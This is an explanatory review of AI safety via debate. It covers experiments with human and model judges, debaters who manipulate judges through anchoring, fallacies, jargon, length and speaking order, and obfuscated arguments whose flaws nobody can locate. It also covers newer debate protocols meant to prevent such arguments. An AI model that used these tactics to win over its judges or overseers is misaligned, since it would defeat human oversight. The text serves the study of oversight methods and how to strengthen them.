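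The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. The questions were hard because they were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about judging a proof or a complex plan.

#### The same debates with model judges

Results for model judges were mixed. Debate helped GPT-5.2 and appeared to harm Claude Sonnet 4. Consultancy harmed Claude more clearly, lowering its accuracy from 84% to 77%. The models could already answer many of the questions, so the researchers also told them to start from a false general belief. With that instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

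The small open models tended to side with whichever argument appeared first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second, and for Gemma-3-4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Carro and colleagues detected this by showing every debate in both orders. A debater that could influence the order during training would have an easy way to win by going first, whichever side it was defending.

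### Claims that people already have views on

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject that stirs stronger feelings than supersonic flight policy. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on it and 34 with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The study again compared debate with assigned consultancy.

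| Judge's general views | Debate: before → after | Assigned consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate beat assigned consultancy by ten points overall (p < 0.01), which is clearer evidence than the technology experiments provide. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for skeptics, and only the 15-point advantage was significant. Debate improved both groups by seven points, so the difference came from the consultancies, which made people with mainstream views worse judges and skeptics somewhat better ones. Rahman and colleagues, however, describe the difference as a greater benefit of debate for people with mainstream views.

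The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy. Someone can hold mainstream views about the pandemic and still not know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The experiment therefore tested whether debate works for people with different outlooks more than it tested whether debate can correct firmly held beliefs.

When a single consultant argued for a false answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right answer kept it. Far fewer judges abandoned the right answer in debate, where one debater always defended it. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

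Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that baseline after debate and worse after consultancy. They were overconfident in both conditions, particularly when they reported more than 80% confidence.

These consultants were assigned their answers, so the results don't show whether debate works better than deferring to an adviser that is usually right. They also don't show that debate helps people judge disputed climate claims, because Rahman and colleagues tested those claims only with model judges.

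### Rhetoric that changes verdicts

The debaters in both studies were ordinary models that nobody had trained to exploit a judge. Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried emotional appeals or rapport. A debater rewarded for winning might learn to argue differently.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what could happen when a debater exploits human biases. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. For each story, the researchers made an ordinary debate and several versions in which one side tried to exploit a human bias. The four kinds of manipulation were anchoring (in which early information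 has too much influence), logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon and excessive length. The manipulative side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

Each of 369 people judged one debate, for $4.50 plus 50 cents if they named the right culprit. On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That figure is half the difference in verdicts between debates where one side manipulated and debates where the other did. By this estimate, an honest side that would otherwise win 60% of the time would win roughly 51% if the liar manipulates and 69% if the honest side does.

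The estimated effects of individual kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, since at most about 80 people saw each kind. The length condition also gave the manipulative side an extra supporting reason, so part of its estimated effect may come from a better argument.

#### What the 8.6 points measure

Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates on six language models before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the manipulative side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and unscreened jargon or fallacies might have a smaller effect. On the other hand, a debater in training would also keep the tactics that worked, and it would have far more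 attempts and learn from the actual judge's verdicts.

The researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent had no chance to respond to the manipulation. An honest debater couldn't, for example, point out a false choice. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to rhetoric in a debate, but it doesn't test whether an opponent who points out the trick can counter it, as debate is supposed to allow.

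When asked afterwards, only 30% of people correctly named the side that was using manipulation, and 11% identified the kind. Those who named it correctly had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Accuracy also varied with speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the one for rhetoric, but it may be due to differences between the stories. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

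### Does equal persuasive skill cancel out?

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models can be highly persuasive in one-to-one conversations, especially when they tailor their arguments to the listener. A person who hears from only one such model has good reason to worry. In a debate, both sides are equally skilled, so one might hope that their persuasiveness would cancel out and the judge would decide on the evidence.

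Some evidence supports this. In the technology debates, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and more people switched towards the truth than away from it. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could rely on verified quotations, were also more accurate with stronger pairs of debaters than with weaker ones. Liu and colleagues' statistical model assumes that manipulation adds a fixed amount to one side's chances on a logarithmic scale, so equal amounts on both sides would cancel exactly, but the researchers never ran a debate in which both sides used manipulation.

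Giving both sides equally skilled debaters doesn't help when the judge's mistake favours only one side. Bob is as good as Alice at the prime-counting game, but he loses at 91 because the judge's mistake supports her false claim. He could probably correct this arithmetic mistake by explaining that 91 is 7 × 13. An explanation is less likely to work if the judge still can't recognise the mistake after hearing it, or if the mistake follows from a belief they are unwilling to give up. In the technology debates, most judges who began with a false general belief were still wrong at the end, even though both debaters were the same model.

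Two strong persuaders might also make the evidence count for less. If both speak with great authority, and the judge responds to authority rather than evidence, the verdict could be close to random. This would remove the honest side's advantage, which training depends on, even though it wouldn't favour the liar.

### Juries and the diversity of judges

Since independent errors average out, one remedy is to use more judges. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards.

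| How the group decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements were significant (p = 0.028), and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method in the human experiments. But most of the 19-point gain came from the debate, not the voting. Across the three experiments, people were right 59% of the time after reading a debate, and a majority of three independent people with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the result in the right direction for only two more groups.

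A group's accuracy depended much more on its members than on how it counted votes. With weighted voting, the half of the groups where most members had started with the right general belief reached 86% accuracy, while the other half reached 44%. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it can strengthen errors that most of the group share.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. In another experiment, small groups read a debate and then talked online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

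Carro and colleagues ran similar tests with panels of language models, giving some members a true general belief and others a false one. Increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to make the panel slightly less accurate, and forcing members to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Members who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than members who alone held the wrong one. When panels of seven were drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This supports the idea that judges should differ from one another, but the researchers also gave these members different demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

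Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence unless the judges tend to make different mistakes. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* is a theoretical study of courts and juries that someone powerful has captured. If the captor forces the members to agree, unanimity becomes a sign of capture, and the best defence is a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. In debate, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could similarly win a unanimous verdict by exploiting a weakness that every judge shares. But judges may also agree because the question is easy, so ignoring unanimous verdicts would discard many correct ones.

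### Training judges and letting them abstain

Training might reduce errors that a jury would only repeat. Liu and colleagues gave every participant a practice round with immediate feedback, and the manipulation still worked. But one round isn't much training, and it included no warning about rhetoric.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and scoring criteria, as courts and debating competitions do, to encourage them to consider the evidence and logic separately before reaching a verdict. This is plausible because, among the 242 people in their study who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But the people who noticed the physical evidence may have been more careful readers, or it may have been decisive in the easier stories, so telling everyone to look for it might not have the same effect.

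Training also requires a way to tell whether a judge has improved. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal posted on an online forum, would have judges rate each sub-claim as true or false and then use a measure from psychology called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A trusting judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1. So does a suspicious judge who accepts 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones. They are equally good at telling true from false, and differ only in how readily they accept a claim. Measuring that ability separately from readiness to accept is useful because a warning about manipulation could make people reject more claims, both true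 and false, without making them better at telling them apart.

The proposal would also add a third model, trained on data from psychology experiments, to flag or block sub-claims that seem likely to exploit a bias. Nobody has tested it, and according to the essay, the model could miss subtle manipulation or flag honest arguments. A debater could also learn to write manipulative arguments that the model doesn't flag.

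A judge can also decline to decide. Carro and colleagues pooled human verdicts from two of their experiments and kept only those above a confidence threshold.

| Verdicts kept | Share that were right |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of at least 75 | 74.0% |
| Confidence of at least 85 | 75.0% |

The strictest threshold kept 27.6% of the verdicts, from about 60 people, and a quarter of those verdicts were still wrong. Someone deciding whether to approve a proposal could send the other cases to an expert, if one is available. In training, leaving out those cases would avoid many bad rewards, but the remaining examples would probably be easier, and the model would get no feedback on the questions where people most need help.

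Letting judges abstain when they are unsure also depends on confident judges being more likely to be right. This was true of people reading ordinary debates, but it failed badly for some of the model judges. When the researchers altered Gemma-3-4B's internal activity to give it the outlook of someone well informed about science, a debate lowered its accuracy from 62% to 28% while its confidence stayed at 94. People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, as they did after consultancy, when their confidence rose by 16 points. A debater that learned to make people sure of a false answer would therefore pass the confidence threshold more easily than an honest one that left them with reasonable doubts.

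## Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a judge who never made a mistake could reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater didn't know where the error was. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. If he knew only that her total was wrong, he would have to guess which half was wrong at each step. If she had lied about just one of the 16 numbers, his four guesses would lead him to it one time in 16. For the numbers up to 2^100, he would have to guess right 100 times in a row.

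An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are flawed, but neither debater knows which ones. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem in *Debate update* after running debates between people about physics. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge can't simply side with a debater who says that a complicated argument probably has a mistake somewhere. Some true conclusions also need long arguments that a single error would ruin, and a dishonest debater can say the same thing about those. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees one debater say it is probably sound and the other say it probably has a mistake.

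This difficulty doesn't arise in Irving and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They had already pointed out that real debaters might be unable to play perfectly. Barnes and Christiano later observed that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this difficulty, and that the result was hard to tell apart from honest argument.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

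Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A judge who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of such a flaw should therefore lower that estimate only to 49.5% after checking 20 steps and finding no error.

| Steps checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding a flaw if there is one | Chance if there are 50 |
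|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 50% | Almost 100% |

Random checks work well for an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They are nearly useless when a single flaw can make the argument fail, unless the judge can check most of it. The honest debater can't do better because it can only guess at random where the flaw is, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes.

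A debater defending a true conclusion may also have an argument that probably contains a mistake. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37% (0.999^1000). For 90% confidence in the whole argument, each step has to be about 99.99% reliable. So an opponent who says "there's probably a mistake in there somewhere" may be right.

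### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. The debaters understood physics better than the judges. They argued about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

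In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted judges to reach the correct verdict over 90% of the time, spending at most ten minutes on each debate. Their early free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team looked for the trick that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to stop it, and tried again.

One trick was to dodge the honest debater's pointed questions by pretending not to understand them or answering with a different question. The team introduced a stricter format, in which each debater lists a few short claims and the other objects to specific ones. The next round covers only one of the disputed claims, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

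#### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

The stricter format made another trick, changing the meaning of a word, more useful. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but no water spills, because the ice only takes up room that the air took up before. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so the honest side struggled to explain the switch.

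The team responded with cross-examination, in which the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the opponent. If it consistently says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilled water. If it gives different answers when asked again, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

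Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers designed substitutes to use in debates between humans. The debaters could replay the debate from the earlier round, or one could question the other's teammate, who had seen only the part up to the disputed claim. With perfect debaters, cross-examination also expands the class of problems a quick judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has evidence that a computer can check, but that evidence may be exponentially long.

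A dishonest debater could also stall by repeatedly steering the debate to an irrelevant point. The remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they chose the next point. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that an honest debater who keeps accepting the deductions will reach the flaw and win back the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument never finds a flaw, so they don't recover theirs.

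These remedies all help an honest debater show the judge where the flaw is, but only if the debater already knows.

#### The debate about two pipes

In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. She believed that, ignoring friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. It argued that the pressure would be higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was mistaken.

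She could still have offered the judge the perpetual motion argument, which is shorter and perhaps more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and debate is supposed to avoid that by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

Barnes and Christiano later concluded that a dishonest debater could probably make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. In their examples, nobody could tell from the first few branches which half of the argument contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require checking every step.

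Honest arguments were often long too. In one case, the researchers had written out less than half of an argument and it already had around 30 steps. When they compared the two sides' answers to the smallest questions, the largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of them. If each of 30 independent steps were 99% reliable, all 30 would be right only 74% of the time.

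#### How strong the evidence is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments and is likely to recur in some settings. The phrase "emerged naturally" fits the pipe debate better than the later examples, which the researchers constructed on purpose.

Barnes was more cautious and told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that debaters could do this. They had made several such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could get good at making them with practice. They also hadn't systematically given the arguments to other physics experts to see whether those experts could find the flaws. The experiments give a good reason to worry about obfuscated arguments, but they don't show how often a dishonest debater could win with one.

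### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. The question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says yes. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and this number fails the test. The debater also supplies a proof that the test is reliable.

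The dishonest debater says no, picks a number *X*, and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. There is no prime factor of *X* or larger.

Together, these claims would mean the number has no factors at all. At least one must be false, and the honest debater knows this but can't tell which. If the number were 91, the honest debater would just name 7. With RSA-2048, anyone who could reliably say whether there was a factor below any given *X* could keep halving the range and find the smaller prime after about a thousand answers. A debater who could locate the flaw could therefore factor the number, which is far beyond what the debaters can do.

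*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. At most two of those claims are false. The opponent would have to check every interval to be sure of finding a false claim, and for a number this size, even one interval could contain too many candidates to try.

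The dishonest debater can also reply that the proof about the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere, which looks like the same complaint.

But Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail, because a flaw would be much easier to find in one argument than in the other. The proof about the primality test is fairly short, so if a capable opponent can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Factoring is so hard that failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that there isn't one. An honest debater might well be able to explain this to a judge, who could then learn to distrust any argument that depends on nobody finding a factor.

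The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no comparable way to tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

### From a hidden flaw to a limit on debate

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be much less powerful than the original theorem suggested. Their reasoning depends on five premises.

1. The debaters have limited computing power and can't search every part of a very long argument.
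2. A system can know that an answer is right without knowing a short argument for it that the judge could follow.
3. A dishonest debater can often find a long argument for a false answer that has only a few flaws, in places neither side can identify.
4. Some true answers have only long arguments that a few errors would also ruin.
5. The honest debater can't convince the judge to trust one kind of argument and not the other.

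If all five hold, no simple rule for judging works. A judge who accepts any argument in which the opponent fails to show a flaw will accept false conclusions. If the judge instead rejects long arguments whenever the opponent insists they contain a flaw, many true conclusions will lose too.

#### What limited debaters can support

Barnes and Christiano express the resulting limit by comparing debate to a class of problems called MA, which is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He writes one proof, whose length grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. Arthur has to check it in polynomial time and may flip coins while doing so. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if:

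- whenever the answer is yes, some proof convinces Arthur with a probability of at least 2/3;
- whenever the answer is no, no proof convinces him with a probability above 1/3.

Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who can flip coins. Such debaters can write out a polynomial-length argument in full for a checker to go through, but they can explore only part of an exponentially long one, and the rest may contain a flaw.

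The case for this limit rests on an analogy with complexity theory, not a proof about real debates. Even if the limit holds, debaters could still support conclusions whose arguments are too long for a person to read, as long as the systems have enough computing power to go through the whole argument during training. But if an argument is too large for anyone to write down, a debate that follows one path through it would not justify trusting all of it.

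A reader of *Debate update* suggested that each debater write out a full argument in advance, so the other could quote a contradiction or an unsupported claim. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but only covers arguments short enough to write down.

#### Why expertise may not reveal the flaw

A system could know that an answer is wrong without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it. People are often in this position. Someone who knows that perpetual motion is impossible can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine before finding the mistake in the inventor's calculations. Knowing that the conclusion is false may offer little help in checking a particular line of the calculation.

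Experts who have to explain an answer without their usual concepts and shortcuts need a longer argument, and its steps may not match how they think about the problem. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with a step-by-step argument a layperson could check.

A model's intuition can be even harder to defend. Suppose a model has learned a rule of thumb that worked on millions of training examples. To justify the rule in a debate, it could report how well the rule did on each half of the data and let the opponent challenge one of the figures. But Barnes pointed out that neither debater is likely to have retained those results, since training leaves a model with the rule but no record of every case that supported it.

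Another reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. This might work if the warning signs were easy to explain. In mechanics, Barnes sometimes found an argument suspicious because she would have expected a simpler one based on energy. But her suspicion came from having solved many physics problems, and she doubted it would persuade a judge. In quantum physics, she wouldn't have known what a reasonable argument looked like.

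#### Whether such arguments are common

The premise most open to doubt is that dishonest debaters can often find these arguments. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread the possible error over many steps without revealing that it is flawed. That is easy with claims about the factors of a large number, but in many other cases a lie might soon lead to a contradiction. If researchers could identify where obfuscation is possible, they could avoid using debate there.

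The reply was that weaker versions probably occur often. If the task is to find the best design, Alice can offer the best one she has found and claim that nothing better exists, even if she suspects that more work would produce a better one. But giving Bob more time or computing power would usually let him find the better design. Factoring is different because he gets no partial success, and a great deal of extra work may still leave him with nothing.

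### Letting a computer check every step

The problem would disappear if a machine could reliably check the entire argument, because neither debater would have to know where the flaw was and the judge wouldn't have to choose which steps to check. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean can now do this even for very long proofs.

Someone first has to translate the proof into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips many obvious steps, but Lean requires every one. This translation used to be extremely slow, but AI systems now do much of it.

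In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code over 24 days.

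The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results on which the classification depends. A 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

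A false step had remained in an important mathematical proof for 40 years. If the step took up one page, someone checking 300 of the proof's 15,000 pages at random would have had a 2% chance of reading it. The case shows that a flaw can go unnoticed for decades even when experts read the proof, and that finding a flaw in an argument doesn't prove its conclusion false. It wasn't an obfuscated argument, because nobody had set out to deceive anyone and the conclusion was true.

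#### What people still have to check

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Someone could easily state this in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and the statement would then be false because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution.

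Lean would accept that sentence as a well-formed statement but reject any attempt to prove it. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that a statement is right, and for the classification of finite simple groups, Xena describes it as by far the strongest evidence available. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, which is a lot to read but far less than the proof.

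A proof can also be correct but establish less than people assume. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't include the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One of those papers contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary.

Debate might help with this remaining check. An opponent who noticed the problem with zero could show it to the judge in one line, and the judge wouldn't have to understand the proof.

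### When the steps depend on human judgement

Many of the questions people want to settle by debate don't have a formal version. A proof checker like Lean can't determine whether a study has a serious methodological flaw, whether a law gives an official too much power, or whether a research plan is safe enough to approve. Somebody would first have to define "serious", "too much" and "safe enough" precisely, and a debater could then exploit any gap between the definition and what people meant.

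Formalising only the logic wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a laboratory director receives an argument that a plan is safe, and the argument depends on 1,000 separate judgements about equipment, biology and staff behaviour all being correct. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the judgements, but not that the judgements are correct. If each independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are.

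A model trained to predict people's judgements could check all 1,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano considered a checker of this kind for arguments short enough to write out in full. But to tell a sound argument from one with a single flaw, it would have to make far fewer than one mistake per 1,000 steps. If it wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps, it would raise about ten objections to a sound argument. A person could review those objections, but wouldn't catch a flawed step that the checker had accepted.

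The people whose judgements the model predicts aren't that reliable either. In the physics debates, asking judges for 99% confidence on small questions already seemed unreasonable, and a fragile argument with 1,000 steps would need about 99.99% on each step. Newer debate rules, including those from Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al., therefore require arguments whose conclusions still hold if the steps contain small errors.

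## Debate rules designed to prevent obfuscated arguments

When Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, they had no fix. Theorists have since proposed three sets of rules meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The 2023 rules require one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument so that her opponent, Bob, can check every step. Under the 2025 rules, Bob only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Under the 2026 rules, Alice loses if a few small errors could overturn her conclusion.

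Each proposal comes with a proof that its rules have two properties. Suppose Alice makes a claim and Bob disputes it. The rules have *completeness* if an honest Alice can win whenever her claim is true, whatever Bob does. They have *soundness* if an honest Bob can stop her from winning whenever her claim is false, whatever she does. Neither property is much use alone. For example, rules that made the judge reject every claim would have soundness, but nobody would learn anything from the debates. Where the rules involve chance, these properties may hold only on average or after many repeated debates.

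Irving and colleagues' original theorem had both properties, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. The newer proofs limit how much computing the honest side needs. They also treat human judgement as a black box, so debaters and judges can ask it questions but can't see how it works. The proofs assume its answers are correct, so none of these rules protects against the systematic human errors that *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes as a weak point of debate.

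### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the debaters and the people judging them. One of their examples is a contract written by a language model. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but paying lawyers to read whole contracts just to train a model would be far too expensive. In its simplest form, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* sets out, the debate has three steps:

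1. Alice writes out every step of her argument. Where a step depends on human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once. If the step is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

This debate works like the circuit debate, except that some steps are human judgements instead of gates. A person answers at most one question, however many steps the argument has.

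Alice can't hide a flaw by leaving part of her argument unwritten, because Bob can go through the whole argument, predict what people would say about each step, and find the one she got wrong. The honest debater needs only a little more computing than it takes to work through the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge real systems may not be able to do.

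People also disagree, so a second version of the rules has Alice predict probabilities. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, she might leave out a study and say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small mistakes in these predictions can add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes that if the probabilities at the individual steps change by some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of *K*, not with the length of the argument. But even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, which is too many for human raters. Theorists rarely try to keep such figures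 small, and the researchers' own computer-checked version of the proof uses different figures.

The more basic restriction is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. If an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, Alice has to write a million steps and Bob has to check them all. If the system relies on rules of thumb learned from its entire training data, the full explanation could be as long as the data.

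Alice could avoid most of this by giving the 1,000 steps in her own terms and explaining only the one that Bob disputes. She would then write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob would have to know which of her steps to dispute before seeing the explanations, so she could hide a flaw again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she wrongly says it doesn't, he can produce the factor. The test only works if Bob can make up similar problems whose answers he already knows. He can't do this for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, and the researchers did not find a way to make the idea work in general.

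### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed rules under which Alice has to find an error in Bob's estimates, and Bob no longer has to find the error in her argument. Alice is the "prover", who breaks up the claim, and Bob is the "estimator", who assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
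2. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of them being true or false. If she said that his earlier probability was too high or too low, she gains points if his new probabilities show that she was right and loses points if they show the opposite.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the main claim of the next round. That round starts from step 2, with Bob's probability for the sub-claim.
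5. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error can recover all her earlier losses.

Code reviewers are often in Bob's position. They may suspect that a long piece of code has a bug without being able to say where. Under these rules, a reviewer could give low probabilities to the programmer's claims about the code, and the programmer would have to show that one of those probabilities was wrong.

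#### Why hiding the flaw no longer pays

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which have to be true for her argument to work. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Under the original rules, Bob would have to guess which one is false, and he would guess wrong nine times out of ten.

Under the new rules, he can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She has to pick a sub-claim and let a person judge it.

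If a debater says that a 90% probability is too low for a sub-claim, she gains 0.1 points when the sub-claim turns out to be true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 points when it turns out to be false. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she says 90% is too high. She could gain points on average only if she knew where her own argument was wrong.

Now suppose that all ten sub-claims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob again gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice says that 90% is too low and gains 0.1 points every time. But with 1,000 sub-claims, Bob could say that exactly one was wrong and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice would then gain only 0.001 points, even though Bob had called a true main claim certainly false.

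#### Stable arguments

Bob can get away with this because the argument fails if even one sub-claim is wrong. A stable argument is one whose conclusion survives errors in a few of its sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of

ρ × ε

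of being wrong as a result. This has to hold however the errors are related to one another. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

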